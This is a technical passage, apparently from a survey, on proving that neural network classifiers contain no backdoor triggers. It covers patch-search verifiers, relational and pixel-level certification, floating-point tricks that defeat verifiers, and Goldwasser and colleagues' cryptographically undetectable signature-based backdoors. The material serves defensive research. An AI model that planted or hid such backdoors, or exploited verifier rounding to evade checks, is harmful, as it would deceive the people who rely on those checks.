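Using the same patch variables for all images lets the solver prove results that it couldn't prove by checking each image separately. Suppose one image gets the target label only when the patch variable t is between 0.1 and 0.3, and another only when t is between 0.7 and 0.9. If these ranges still don't overlap after they are loosened, the joint formula has no solution, and the solver proves that no patch works on both images.

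The program repeats this for every patch position. It first quickly checks the numerical bounds for each image. If the target label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest, no patch at this position works on the image, and the program moves on. Otherwise it passes the joint formula to Gurobi, a commercial solver. If Gurobi returns a spurious patch or reaches no answer, an optimisation routine looks for a real one. For each image, the routine measures how far the target label's score falls below the highest other score, then adjusts the patch to reduce the total. If this fails too, the program marks the position as unknown.

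The program calls a batch safe only if it has ruled out every position, so, unlike in VPN, an unfinished search cannot be mistaken for a proof. A "safe" verdict is sound and means that no patch of the given size works on every image in the batch. The method is incomplete because it never splits an undecided ReLU into cases, so it returns "unknown" for some batches that have no trigger.

### From batches to a success rate

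A trigger that sometimes fails will rarely work on every image in a large batch, so Pham and Sun test many small random batches. If a patch has a success rate of at least θ on the test set, it works on all of K randomly chosen images with a probability of at least θᴷ, and the program cannot report such a batch as safe. The share of safe batches is then at most 1 − θᴷ. For K = 5 and θ = 0.9, this limit is about 41.0%. If the program finds many more safe batches than that, a trigger with 90% success is very unlikely.

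To decide how many batches are enough, they use the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses after each observation and stops once the evidence favours one of them strongly enough. Pham and Sun place the hypotheses 0.01 on either side of the 41.0% limit. Under "no trigger" the share of safe batches is p₀ = 0.4195, and under "trigger" it is p₁ = 0.3995. After n batches, of which z were safe, the test computes

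(p₁/p₀)ᶻ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᶻ.

This ratio compares how well the two hypotheses predict the results. With both error rates set to 0.01, the test accepts "no trigger" when the ratio falls to or below 0.01/0.99 (about 0.0101).

Each safe batch multiplies the ratio by p₁/p₀, about 0.952. If all the batches are safe, the test stops at the smallest n for which 0.952ⁿ is at most 0.0101. Taking logarithms of the unrounded values gives n ≥ 4.595/0.04885, or about 94.07, so the test stops after 95 batches. Pham and Sun report the same number for target label 0 on a ReLU network with three hidden layers of ten units.

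A batch that is not safe multiplies the ratio by about 1.034 and delays the decision. Label 2 took 188 batches, which implies that 133 were safe and 55 were not. The safe share, 71%, is still far above 41%. For the other 55, the program either reached no answer or found a patch that worked on the five images but on less than 90% of the test set.

The test needs 95 batches mainly because its two hypotheses are close together. If a trigger with 90% success existed, the chance of six safe batches in a row would be below 1%, and the chance of 95 in a row would be less than 1 in 10³⁶. A test with more widely spaced hypotheses could have reached the same conclusion for label 0 with far less computing.

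Pham and Sun tried batches of 5 and 10 images and minimum success rates of 80% and 90%. Larger batches and lower success rates both bring 1 − θᴷ closer to 1, so the test needs more safe batches. The table gives the minimum number of batches, calculated as above, and Pham and Sun's running times for two ReLU networks.

| Batch size K | Minimum success rate | Fewest batches | Three layers of 10 units | Five layers of 50 units |
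|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95 | 32 minutes | 5 hours 42 minutes |
| 10 | 90% | 150 | 47 minutes | 8 hours 14 minutes |
| 5 | 80% | 155 | 56 minutes | 9 hours 12 minutes |
| 10 | 80% | 206 | 69 minutes | 10 hours (time limit) |

Very small batches, by contrast, would rarely be safe. With K = 1, the program would only have to find a patch that changes the label of one image, which is often possible.

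### Why this is not an exact proof

Because the batches are sampled at random, the test can wrongly accept "no trigger". The settings limit this risk to about 1% for each target label, or at most about 10% across all ten. When nearly every batch is safe, as for label 0, the evidence is much stronger than these limits imply. The conclusion applies only to the 10,000 MNIST test images from which Pham and Sun drew their batches.

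DeepPoly also limits the test because it can leave batches undecided. If enough batches are undecided, the test runs out of time or ends as unknown, even for a network without a trigger. Replacing DeepPoly with an exact verifier would remove this problem but require much more computation per batch, and the sampling error would remain.

VPN's counting argument could remove the sampling error. A patch that succeeds on at least 90% of 10,000 images fails on at most 1,000 of them. If a sound verifier showed, for every position, that at least 1,001 images resist all patches there, no patch could reach 90%. Neither group tried this. The method would work only if enough images resist every possible patch when checked separately, because it does not use the requirement that the same patch be applied to all of them.

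### Results on clean networks

Pham and Sun applied the sequential test to six networks trained on clean digits, two each with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units. DeepPoly has to approximate the smooth curves of sigmoid and tanh with straight lines. The smaller network of each pair had three hidden layers of 10 units, and the larger had five of 50. Testing each network with ten target labels and four settings made 240 tasks. They limited each task to two hours for the smaller networks and ten hours for the larger ones.

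The best setting was K = 5 with a 90% success rate. All ten labels passed for both ReLU networks and the smaller sigmoid network, and nine of ten passed for the larger sigmoid network. The program reached the ten-hour limit on the larger tanh network in all four settings. In the smaller tanh network, it found the two accidental triggers described earlier, for labels 2 and 5.

For the smaller sigmoid network at 80% success, more labels passed with K = 10 than with K = 5, although K = 10 requires more batches. Pham and Sun attribute this to larger batches being easier to clear, since a patch has to work on more images at once. With only five images per batch, the program often ended with spurious patches and no answer.

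A separate experiment covered many more networks but tested a weaker property. Pham and Sun tested 51 clean networks on the first 100 test images. For each target label, they checked whether any single 3-by-3 patch could make the network assign that label to all the images left after filtering. Forty-five of the networks were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. The other six were larger, including one with three layers of 1,024 units and three convolutional networks. The program returned "safe" in 455 of 510 tasks (89%), including every task on the six larger networks. Most of the failures were on tanh networks.

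The larger networks probably passed because this property is fairly easy to prove. To rule out a position, the program needs only one image on which every patch there fails, and the roughly 85 images left after filtering give it many chances to find one. For the same reason, passing is only weak evidence against realistic backdoors. A trigger with a 95% success rate would work on all of 85 random images only about 1% of the time. A network with such a backdoor could pass, and the verdict would be correct, because no patch works on every image. Only the sequential test covers triggers that sometimes fail.

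Running times on the small networks ranged from 14 seconds to just under six hours on a 16-core machine. Tanh networks took about ten times as long as the others, because the program had to examine more images at more positions. The network with three layers of 1,024 units took nearly four hours.

The three convolutional networks had the same structure, but one was trained normally and two were trained to resist small changes to the input. Pham and Sun wanted to know whether such training also helps against backdoors. All three networks passed for every label, so the experiment could not show any benefit beyond speed. The two robust networks took 111 and 190 minutes to verify, and the normally trained one took 195.

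### Recovering planted triggers

Pham and Sun also trained 45 backdoored networks with the same structures as the small clean ones. For each network, they stamped a white 3-by-3 square in a corner of 20% of the training images and gave these images a random target label. The backdoor worked in 33 networks, and their program recovered exactly the planted square in all of them, taking 50 seconds on average. The other 12 networks either gave every image the target label or responded to the square less than 80% of the time, so Pham and Sun did not run the search on them.

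The set-up made the search easier than it would be in a real investigation. Before searching, Pham and Sun stamped the white square on the test images and kept only those that then received the target label. This guaranteed that at least one patch worked on every remaining image. An investigator who does not know the trigger cannot select images this way and would have to search for a patch that works on most of the images.

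The exact match contrasts with VPN, whose patches often differed from the planted square. One likely reason is that VPN's patch had to work on only one image, while here the same patch had to work on every image that passed the filter, which left much less freedom in choosing it. The trigger's colour may also have helped, because white is the highest value a pixel can take and an optimiser that keeps brightening the patch stops exactly there.

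Pham and Sun do not report running the sequential test on the backdoored networks. In theory, the test should almost never clear a network with a 90% trigger. Checking this would take little compute and would also test the program itself, since an error in the code could produce "safe" verdicts that the theorem does not cover.

### Counting misses inside the solver

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, removed the need for batches on which a patch must work every time. They consider a single small change that is added to every image and alters each pixel by at most a fixed amount. For each image, they compute linear lower bounds on the margin by which the correct label beats each other label, with the shared change as the variable. They give each image a second variable that is 1 if these bounds guarantee the correct label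 and 0 if not. A mixed-integer program finds the shared change that minimises the sum of these 0/1 variables, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the sample for any change within the limit. The number of integer variables depends on the number of images and labels but not on the size of the network.

On a four-layer convolutional MNIST network, with changes of at most 6/255 per pixel, the average guaranteed accuracy on samples of 100 images was 78.7% when every image had to receive the same change, compared with 69.0% when each image could have its own worst change. For a larger convolutional network and a limit of 8/255, neither method could guarantee any accuracy.

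Like Pham and Sun, Zeng and colleagues used statistics to generalize from their sample. From 1,000 images, they concluded with at least 90% confidence that the four-layer network's accuracy on the whole population stays above 84.7% under any shared change within the limit.

The method works poorly for bright patches. Zeng and colleagues tried it on networks with a BadNets trigger, which can change a pixel from black to white. A limit on pixel changes that is large enough to include this trigger lets every pixel in the image take any value, and at that limit the guaranteed accuracy of poisoned and clean networks no longer differed. With a faint trigger of at most 5/255 spread across the image, the poisoned network's guaranteed accuracy dropped sharply before the limit reached 5/255, while the clean network's fell less.

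For the bright trigger, they used a heuristic that, like VPN's use of transfer, starts from the training data. They trained new networks on the poisoned data with a method that builds resistance to small input changes, then compared the guaranteed accuracy for each class. It stayed high only for the target label. An investigator can use this result to identify the label an attacker chose, but the method proves nothing about a network supplied without its training data.

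### Trigger shapes and network sizes

Both 2022 studies searched only for fixed square patches. Pham and Sun explain how their method could handle other cases, but they did not test these extensions. An analyst can cover an irregularly shaped trigger with a square large enough to contain it, although a larger square makes an unknown result more likely. If a backdoor acts only on images of one class, such as photographs of one employee, the analyst can restrict the batches to that class. The constraints remain linear for a trigger that blends into the image at a known strength.

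Triggers that cover the whole image are harder to check because they leave every pixel free, which makes DeepPoly's bounds so loose that the program would probably return "unknown". Other triggers have no simple description in terms of pixels. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that certified robustness does not help against backdoors that do not behave like universal perturbations. Its examples include semantic backdoors, which respond to a feature of the scene, and physical backdoors, which respond to a real object in front of the camera.

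The size of network these methods can handle depends on the claim being checked. VPN found a trigger in a traffic-sign network with 139,515 parameters. For networks with up to 1,024 units per layer, Pham and Sun proved that no 3-by-3 patch worked on all of their selected images. The largest network for which they proved the more useful claim, that no such patch reaches a 90% success rate, had five layers of 50 units, and the proof took nearly six hours. Later verifiers that compare several inputs at once have raised some of these limits.

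Neither study tried to prove that no patch works on every image in a region, a problem Wurm showed to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Pham and Sun's "safe" verdict on a batch does imply that no single patch works on all possible images, but that is true of nearly any trained network, with or without a backdoor.

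## Which triggers, networks and arithmetic current proofs cover

The 2022 experiments ruled out 3-by-3 patches with a 90% success rate on networks of up to 250 hidden units. Later verifiers handle larger networks and other changes, such as a faint pattern over the whole image or a few altered pixels anywhere in it. Their proofs usually assume exact real-number arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations.

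### One change shared by many inputs

Relational verification proves a statement about several runs of a network at once. A universal perturbation links the runs because every image receives the same change. Zeng and colleagues use this link only after computing linear bounds for each image separately. Banerjee and Singh's program RACoon, presented in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024), uses it while computing the bounds.

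Suppose the shared change is a single number δ between −1 and 1. The correct label wins by at least 0.5 + δ on one image and by at least 0.5 − δ on another. Either bound can fall to −0.5, so a verifier that checks the images separately can't prove that either keeps its correct label. But the two bounds average 0.5 for every δ, so at least one of the images keeps its correct label whatever δ is.

For n images, RACoon gives each image i a weight λᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. Let aᵢ be the lower bound on the margin of image i before any change, Lᵢⱼ the slope of that bound in pixel j, and ε the largest change allowed in a pixel. The weighted average of the margins is then at least

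Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε · Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢⱼ|.

If this number is positive, no shared change can flip all n images. In the example, both weights are ½ and the slopes are 1 and −1, so the slopes cancel and the result is 0.5.

If a ReLU with input z could be on or off, α·z is a valid lower bound on its output for any slope α between 0 and 1. RACoon uses gradient ascent to adjust the α values of several images together with the weights. Every setting gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the ascent doesn't find the best one. To save time, RACoon does this only for small groups drawn from the images that came closest to passing on their own.

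A mixed-integer program then uses these bounds to calculate an upper limit on how many images the worst shared change can flip, as in the method by Zeng and colleagues. With 20 images and ten labels, this program needs about 200 integer variables, whereas an exact encoding of a network with 3,000 ReLUs could need 60,000.

Banerjee and Singh tested groups of 20 MNIST images and groups of 10 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table shows the average share of images that provably keep the correct label under any shared change within the limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

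| Data and network | Largest change per pixel | Images checked separately | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon | RACoon's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary training | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% | 5.2 s |
| MNIST, small, robust training | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% | 2.0 s |
| MNIST, large, robust training | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, small, ordinary training | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 7.2 s |
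| CIFAR-10, small, robust training | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, large, robust training | 3/255 | 17.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 11.9 s |

A percentage that looks poor as a robustness guarantee can still rule out a strong backdoor. A trigger with a 90% success rate would leave at most 10% of the images from other classes with their correct label. Even the 25% in the last row is above that limit, which rules out such a trigger, at least on the sampled images.

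The limits on the size of the change matter more, because a white square on a black background changes some pixels by 1, five times the largest limit in the table. An analyst could instead let only the patch pixels vary, but over their full range, as Pham and Sun do. The bounds would then be looser, and these results don't show how many images would still pass.

### Splitting cases across several images

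RACoon never splits an undecided ReLU into an on case and an off case, so it can fail to prove true properties. Its successor, RABBit, adds this splitting. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh) describes two ways to do it.

One way is to split ReLUs in all the copies of the network at once and use the shared change in every case. This gives tight bounds but allows few cases per image. With three images and time for 1,000 cases, each image's ReLUs get only about ten, because every case for one image must be combined with every case for the others. The other way is to split each image's ReLUs separately, which allows about 333 cases per image but uses the shared change only at the start. RABBit runs both and combines the results. For example, if it proves that no change makes the network misclassify every image in a group, it adds the constraint that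 at least one of them is classified correctly.

Suresh and colleagues used groups of 50 images and allowed each program 50 minutes per group. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and changes of at most 1/255, RACoon guaranteed 45.4% of the images and RABBit 65.4%. But α,β-CROWN, which splits cases and checks each image separately, reached 62.2%. On an MNIST network, the figures were 60.6% for RACoon, 84.2% for the best program that checks images separately, and 84.8% for RABBit. Across all nine settings, RABBit beat the best earlier program by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

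Most of the improvement over RACoon therefore came from splitting cases, which ordinary verifiers already do. With a minute per image, an analyst can get close to the best relational result by checking images one by one, at least for faint changes to the whole image. This also makes VPN's counting argument more promising as a way to avoid sampling error, because that argument relies on such separate checks.

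All these guarantees concern a finite sample. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead verifies a property of a region: whenever two inputs in the region differ by at most ε in each pixel, the network's outputs differ by at most δ. If a network has this property, a trigger that changes each pixel by at most ε cannot change the output by more than δ anywhere in the region.

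The program SABRE tracks the difference between the two runs at each unit and splits the proof into cases according to whether that difference is positive or negative. The networks had between 305 and 9,518 units. An earlier program without splitting proved 115 of the 817 properties, and SABRE proved another 204, with time limits ranging from seven minutes to two hours. Some of the remaining properties may be false. For the image networks, each region contained only images that differed from a given one by at most 12/256 per pixel, so a proof covers near-copies of one picture and not all pictures of a stop sign.

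### A few pixels at any position

A small trigger may change a few pixels by any amount. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that an image keeps its label when an attacker changes at most a given number of pixels, at any positions and to any values. For five pixels in a 28-by-28 image, the proof must cover about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of positions.

The FocusBranch method avoids listing every set of pixels that could be changed. Suppose the correct label wins by a margin of 2.0 on an image with six pixels, and a linear bound shows that changing each pixel reduces the margin by at most 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, respectively. Any two changes reduce the margin by at most 1.7, so the label is safe against two. Three changes could reduce it by as much as 2.2, so the bound alone doesn't show whether the label is safe against three. But any three that include the fourth pixel reduce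 the margin by at most 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.9, and any three that include the fifth or sixth reduce it by at most 1.8. Of the 20 possible sets of three, only the set containing the first three pixels needs a closer check.

FocusBranch applies this reasoning repeatedly. When a bound fails, it fixes one more changed pixel and computes new bounds, or it divides a large set of pixels into smaller, overlapping ones. For example, three sets of three pixels can contain all six pairs that four pixels form. Before searching, it tries some of the subproblems and chooses the plan with the shortest predicted time. If the bound still fails after every changed pixel is fixed, FocusBranch passes that case to a mixed-integer solver, so the method is exact if the solver is.

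Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. With five changed pixels, the program FocusBranch proved 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The strongest earlier program proved 42.5% on the fully connected networks and 61.4% on the convolutional ones.

If an image passes the check, no trigger of up to five pixels works on it, whatever the trigger's shape, position or colour, and even if the attacker chooses a new one for each image. The image therefore counts against the success rate of every such trigger. In a test set of 1,000 images, a little over a hundred proofs spread evenly over the classes would be enough to show that no such trigger reaches a 90% success rate. These proofs would take a little over two hours on the fully connected networks,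 at 75 seconds each, and the result would have no sampling error.

This would cover the single-pixel trigger from the BadNets experiments but not the white 3-by-3 square, which has nine pixels. There are about 2.9 × 10²⁰ ways to place nine pixels in a 28-by-28 image, but an analyst who assumes they form a 3-by-3 square has only 676 positions to check.

### Counting the inputs on which a trigger works

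A solver can find an input on which a trigger fails, but this does not show how often the trigger works. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (2019), Baluta and colleagues count the triggered inputs that receive the target label. They use binarized networks, whose weights and hidden activations take only two values, so that the whole network translates into a logical formula.

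Suppose the trigger is fixed and three other pixels can each be black or white. If the network returns the target label unless all three are white, the trigger works on seven of the eight inputs, a success rate of 87.5%. Larger networks have too many inputs to list, so the program estimates the count. The estimate lies within a chosen factor of the true count, with a probability the user chooses.

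Counting gives a trigger's success rate over an entire region of inputs, which the methods based on test images cannot give. But it only works for a trigger that the analyst already suspects. A count over all pixel combinations also gives equal weight to images that look like noise, so the rate may differ from the rate on real photographs.

### The networks that verifiers attempt

The 2026 verification competition included 553 networks and 3,618 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table shows some of them, with the average time limit per query, calculated from the total time for each set of problems.

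| Problem set | Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Convolutional | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 101 s |
| TinyImageNet photographs | Convolutional | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 101 s |
| Traffic signs | Convolutional, two-valued activations | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min |
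| Photographs | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 101 s |
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional | 138 million | 150,000 | 20 min |

Most of the programs ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The programs attempted these problems but did not necessarily solve them. The competition can include networks that are still too hard because a program loses no points for running out of time. Banerjee and Singh report that RACoon does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs. Suresh and colleagues report the same for RABBit and for deterministic verifiers in general.

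The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the two input ranges into small pieces and check each one. A trigger query has fewer free inputs than a query about a whole image, but dividing their ranges can still soon take a lot of computation. A 3-by-3 greyscale patch has nine free inputs. Cutting each range in half gives 512 pieces, and cutting each into quarters gives 262,144, for each combination of patch position and image.

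Deployed models are much larger than most of these networks. The base version of the original vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the vision transformers in the table. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and 30 numerical inputs. Researchers who look for triggers in full-size language models therefore use methods that do not give exact proofs.

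Until recently, the competition's standard query format could not describe several runs of one network, which a query about a patch shared by five images requires. A new version, released in 2026, allows multiple networks and multiple runs. All the problem sets in the main track now use the new format, although some programs still fall back on the old one for constructs they do not support.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

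Most neural networks run on floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than single precision has and rounds to 2²⁴. Double precision has room for the extra digit and gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both precisions.

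A network adds up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images it processes at once. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny compared with the margin between two labels in an honestly trained network, but a dishonest supplier can choose weights that make them significant relative to that margin.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tested eight verifiers on MNIST classifiers with planted behaviour that depends on the environment the network runs in, and every verifier missed some of it. The behaviour does not need a pattern in the image, so a proof that no patch works can be correct for the network in real-number arithmetic while the deployed network misclassifies ordinary images.

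Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the verifier would still analyse the real-number network. The competition organisers deal with a related problem when they check counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted small violations of the limits, so one program could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another program's proof.

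### Fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point numbers are whole-number multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Adding them is the same as adding integers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a sum exceeds the available range. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a way to obtain proofs that hold for the deployed network.

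In the two-pixel classifier from the earlier sections, suppose the hardware limits the patch pixel t to 0.88. In steps of 1/256, the constant 0.8 becomes 205/256, and the largest permitted t is 225/256. On the image (0.5, 0.5), the target label's score is at most 12 × 20/256 − 1, or −0.0625. Every computer that performs these integer operations correctly gets the same result, so the patch fails on all of them.

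The user has to convert the network, test its accuracy again and show that no sum can overflow. The converted network is a different function from the one the supplier delivered, so a proof about the supplier's network may not hold for it. Conversion removes differences caused by the order of addition but does not protect against mistakes in the verifier.

### Verifying the computation as deployed

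A user who wants to keep floating-point numbers can fix the environment the network runs in and verify the computation there. The verifier must use the same precision and the same order of additions as the deployed network. At each step it computes a lower bound, rounded down, and an upper bound, rounded up. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds contain the deployed output when the order of additions is fixed and known.

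Such a proof holds only for one configuration, because a new graphics card, a library update or a different batch size can change the order of additions. Fixing the order may also slow the network down, because parallel hardware gains speed by adding numbers as they become available.

If the order of addition can vary, the bounds have to cover every possible order. There are 34,459,425 ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and one unit in an image classifier may add hundreds. Obvious shortcuts fail; for example, adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest or highest result is NP-hard, but they don't prove it. They expect any practical method to need strong assumptions about the environment, and they don't offer a finished verifier of this kind.

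### Certificates for proofs

A correct method can still give a wrong answer if the program implementing it contains an error. Szász and colleagues also ran an earlier attack that exploits rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation software, and it misled three of the eight verifiers they tested. Ordinary bugs are also a risk. One entrant in the 2026 competition returned invalid counterexamples because of a late bug, and a false proof would have been harder to catch. The second-place program, vibecheck, was built over two months with an AI coding tool, so confidence in its proofs depends heavily on testing.

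A proof certificate lets a second, much simpler program check a verifier's result. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates to Marabou, the verifier that Sun and colleagues used for their digit networks. The certificates rely on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1.

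For the earlier two-pixel classifier, with t at most 0.88 and the image (0.5, 0.5), the patch works only if 12·ReLU(t − 0.8) > 1. If the ReLU is off, the left side is 0, so the patch fails. If it is on, 12t must be greater than 10.6, but multiplying t ≤ 0.88 by 12 gives 12t ≤ 10.56, so the patch fails again. The certificate consists of the two cases and the multiplier 12. A checker uses exact fractions to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multiplier.

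Isac and colleagues almost always produced certificates when verifying networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with little extra computing time. But in general, a certificate needs multipliers for every case at the end of the search, and the number of these cases can grow exponentially. This fits the complexity results, since nobody knows of a short certificate proving that a network has no counterexample.

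Certificates protect against programming errors and rounding errors in the verifier. They do not by themselves cover rounding in the deployed network, because their inequalities describe exact real numbers. For a fixed-point network, an analyst could add a variable for each rounding error and limit its size to half a step. The inequalities would remain linear, so one certificate could cover errors in the verifier and rounding in the network. In the example, the contradiction still holds as long as the combined rounding errors change the score by less than 0.04. In a deep network, these errors add up across layers, so the verifier would fail to prove some cases in which the margin is small.

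## Backdoors built on digital signatures and obfuscation

The patches in the solver experiments were not designed to resist a search. Someone who expects a search can build the backdoor on a cryptographic problem that is easy to solve with a secret key and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible without it. Unlike worst-case complexity results, such problems can make a particular backdoor hard to find.

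*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to tell them how to change a few of the least significant digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but those don't contain the trigger.

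### The undetectability game

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. The first replaces the honest training algorithm and produces a classifier and a secret backdoor key. The second uses the key to change an input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the planter wants. The change may differ for each input, so the definition covers more than fixed-patch triggers.

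"Undetectable" can be defined precisely with a game. A referee tosses a coin, then runs the honest training algorithm if it lands heads and the backdooring algorithm if it lands tails. A tester receives the resulting model, but not the key, and must guess which algorithm produced it. The tester's advantage is the rate at which it answers "backdoored" for backdoored models minus the rate for honestly trained ones. The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a tester that is always right. A tester that answers "backdoored" for 60% of backdoored models and 50% of honestly trained ones has an advantage of 0.1.

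A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time tester has a negligible advantage. "Polynomial-time" and "negligible" are defined relative to a security parameter n, such as the length of the key in bits. A quantity is negligible if, for every fixed k, it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ as n grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

The tester may be any efficient program, including one written by someone who knows the planter's method. The planter therefore loses the game with the white-square networks, because a tester can add a white square to a few digits and check whether the network classifies them all as 7. To win, the planter must at least choose a new random secret for every model.

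The game has black-box and white-box versions, which differ in the tester's access to the model. Both define undetectability relative to one honest training algorithm, so a backdoored model that is indistinguishable from the models one algorithm produces may still be detectable among those of another.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A program generates two linked keys: a signing key, which the signer keeps secret, and a verification key, which the signer publishes. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature, a string of bits that depends on the message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature fits a message, but producing one that fits requires the signing key.

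A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, works on whole numbers from 0 to 32. To sign the message 5, the signer raises it to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 14. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 14, which gives 2,744, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the message. The exponent 7 is the signing key, and the numbers 3 and 33 form the verification key.

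Forging is easy here because there are only 33 possible signatures to try. A forger could also work out the 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. In practice, the number in place of 33 often has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a feasible way to factor such numbers on ordinary computers.

The toy scheme has another weakness. A forger can pick the signature first, say 2, and cube it to get the message 8, for which 2 is a valid signature. To prevent this, signers pass the message through a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random, and sign that string instead.

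A signature scheme is secure if forgers succeed with only negligible probability, even when they have the verification key and can first obtain signatures on many messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but almost all of modern cryptography assumes they do.

### A backdoor that opens only for signed inputs

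In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the input has three parts: the ordinary content w, one bit y for the answer the planter wants, and n bits σ for a signature. The backdoored model checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y. If it is, the model returns the answer y encodes. Otherwise it returns the honest model's answer. The model contains only the verification key, and the planter keeps the signing key as the backdoor key.

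A simpler version of the backdoor activates when the input satisfies a secret n-bit checksum. For any given input, a randomly chosen checksum matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so ordinary tests almost never activate the backdoor. But the model must contain the secret to check it, so anyone who reads the weights can activate the backdoor too. Using a digital signature removes this weakness because the model can check a signature without containing the secret key needed to create one.

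They prove that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The honest and backdoored models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the signing key would require forging a signature, which no efficient program can do except with negligible probability. An efficient tester therefore gets the same answers from both models on every query it makes, and the models have almost the same accuracy.

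A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Each signature fits only the application it came with, so an applicant who buys one altered form from the dishonest company can't use it to alter a friend's. To prove this, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an attacker who generates a new pair of keys and puts the new verification key into the model. This attacker can make any number of triggered inputs without the planter's help. If such inputs helped to find some other weakness in the model, the attacker could find it without seeing any of the planter's.

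The planter changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values of eight bits each. A 512-bit signature and the bit y fit into the lowest bits of 513 of those values, so no value changes by more than 1/255.

### What an exact verifier would answer

A search for a fixed trigger, like Pham and Sun's, would miss this backdoor, because a signature made for one photograph fails on almost all others. An analyst has to allow a different trigger for each input, and so asks whether any setting of the signature bits gives a particular photograph the target label. Suppose the honest model ignores those bits and gives the photograph another label. For the backdoored model, the answer is still yes, because every message has a valid signature. An exact verifier would have to return a counterexample containing a forged signature, and a verifier that could do this in polynomial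 time would break the signature scheme.

A verifier that returned only yes or no would be almost as useful to a forger. The forger asks whether the target label is possible when the first signature bit is 0. If the answer is yes, the forger keeps the 0. If not, the forger sets the bit to 1. The forger then finds the second bit in the same way, and after 512 questions has a complete signature.

Trying every signing key is infeasible even for moderate key lengths. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines that each tested a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try them all. Some schemes need longer keys for the same protection because they can be attacked faster than by trying every key. Elliptic-curve signatures, for example, typically use 256-bit keys, and the best known general attacks that run on ordinary computers take about 2¹²⁸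 steps.

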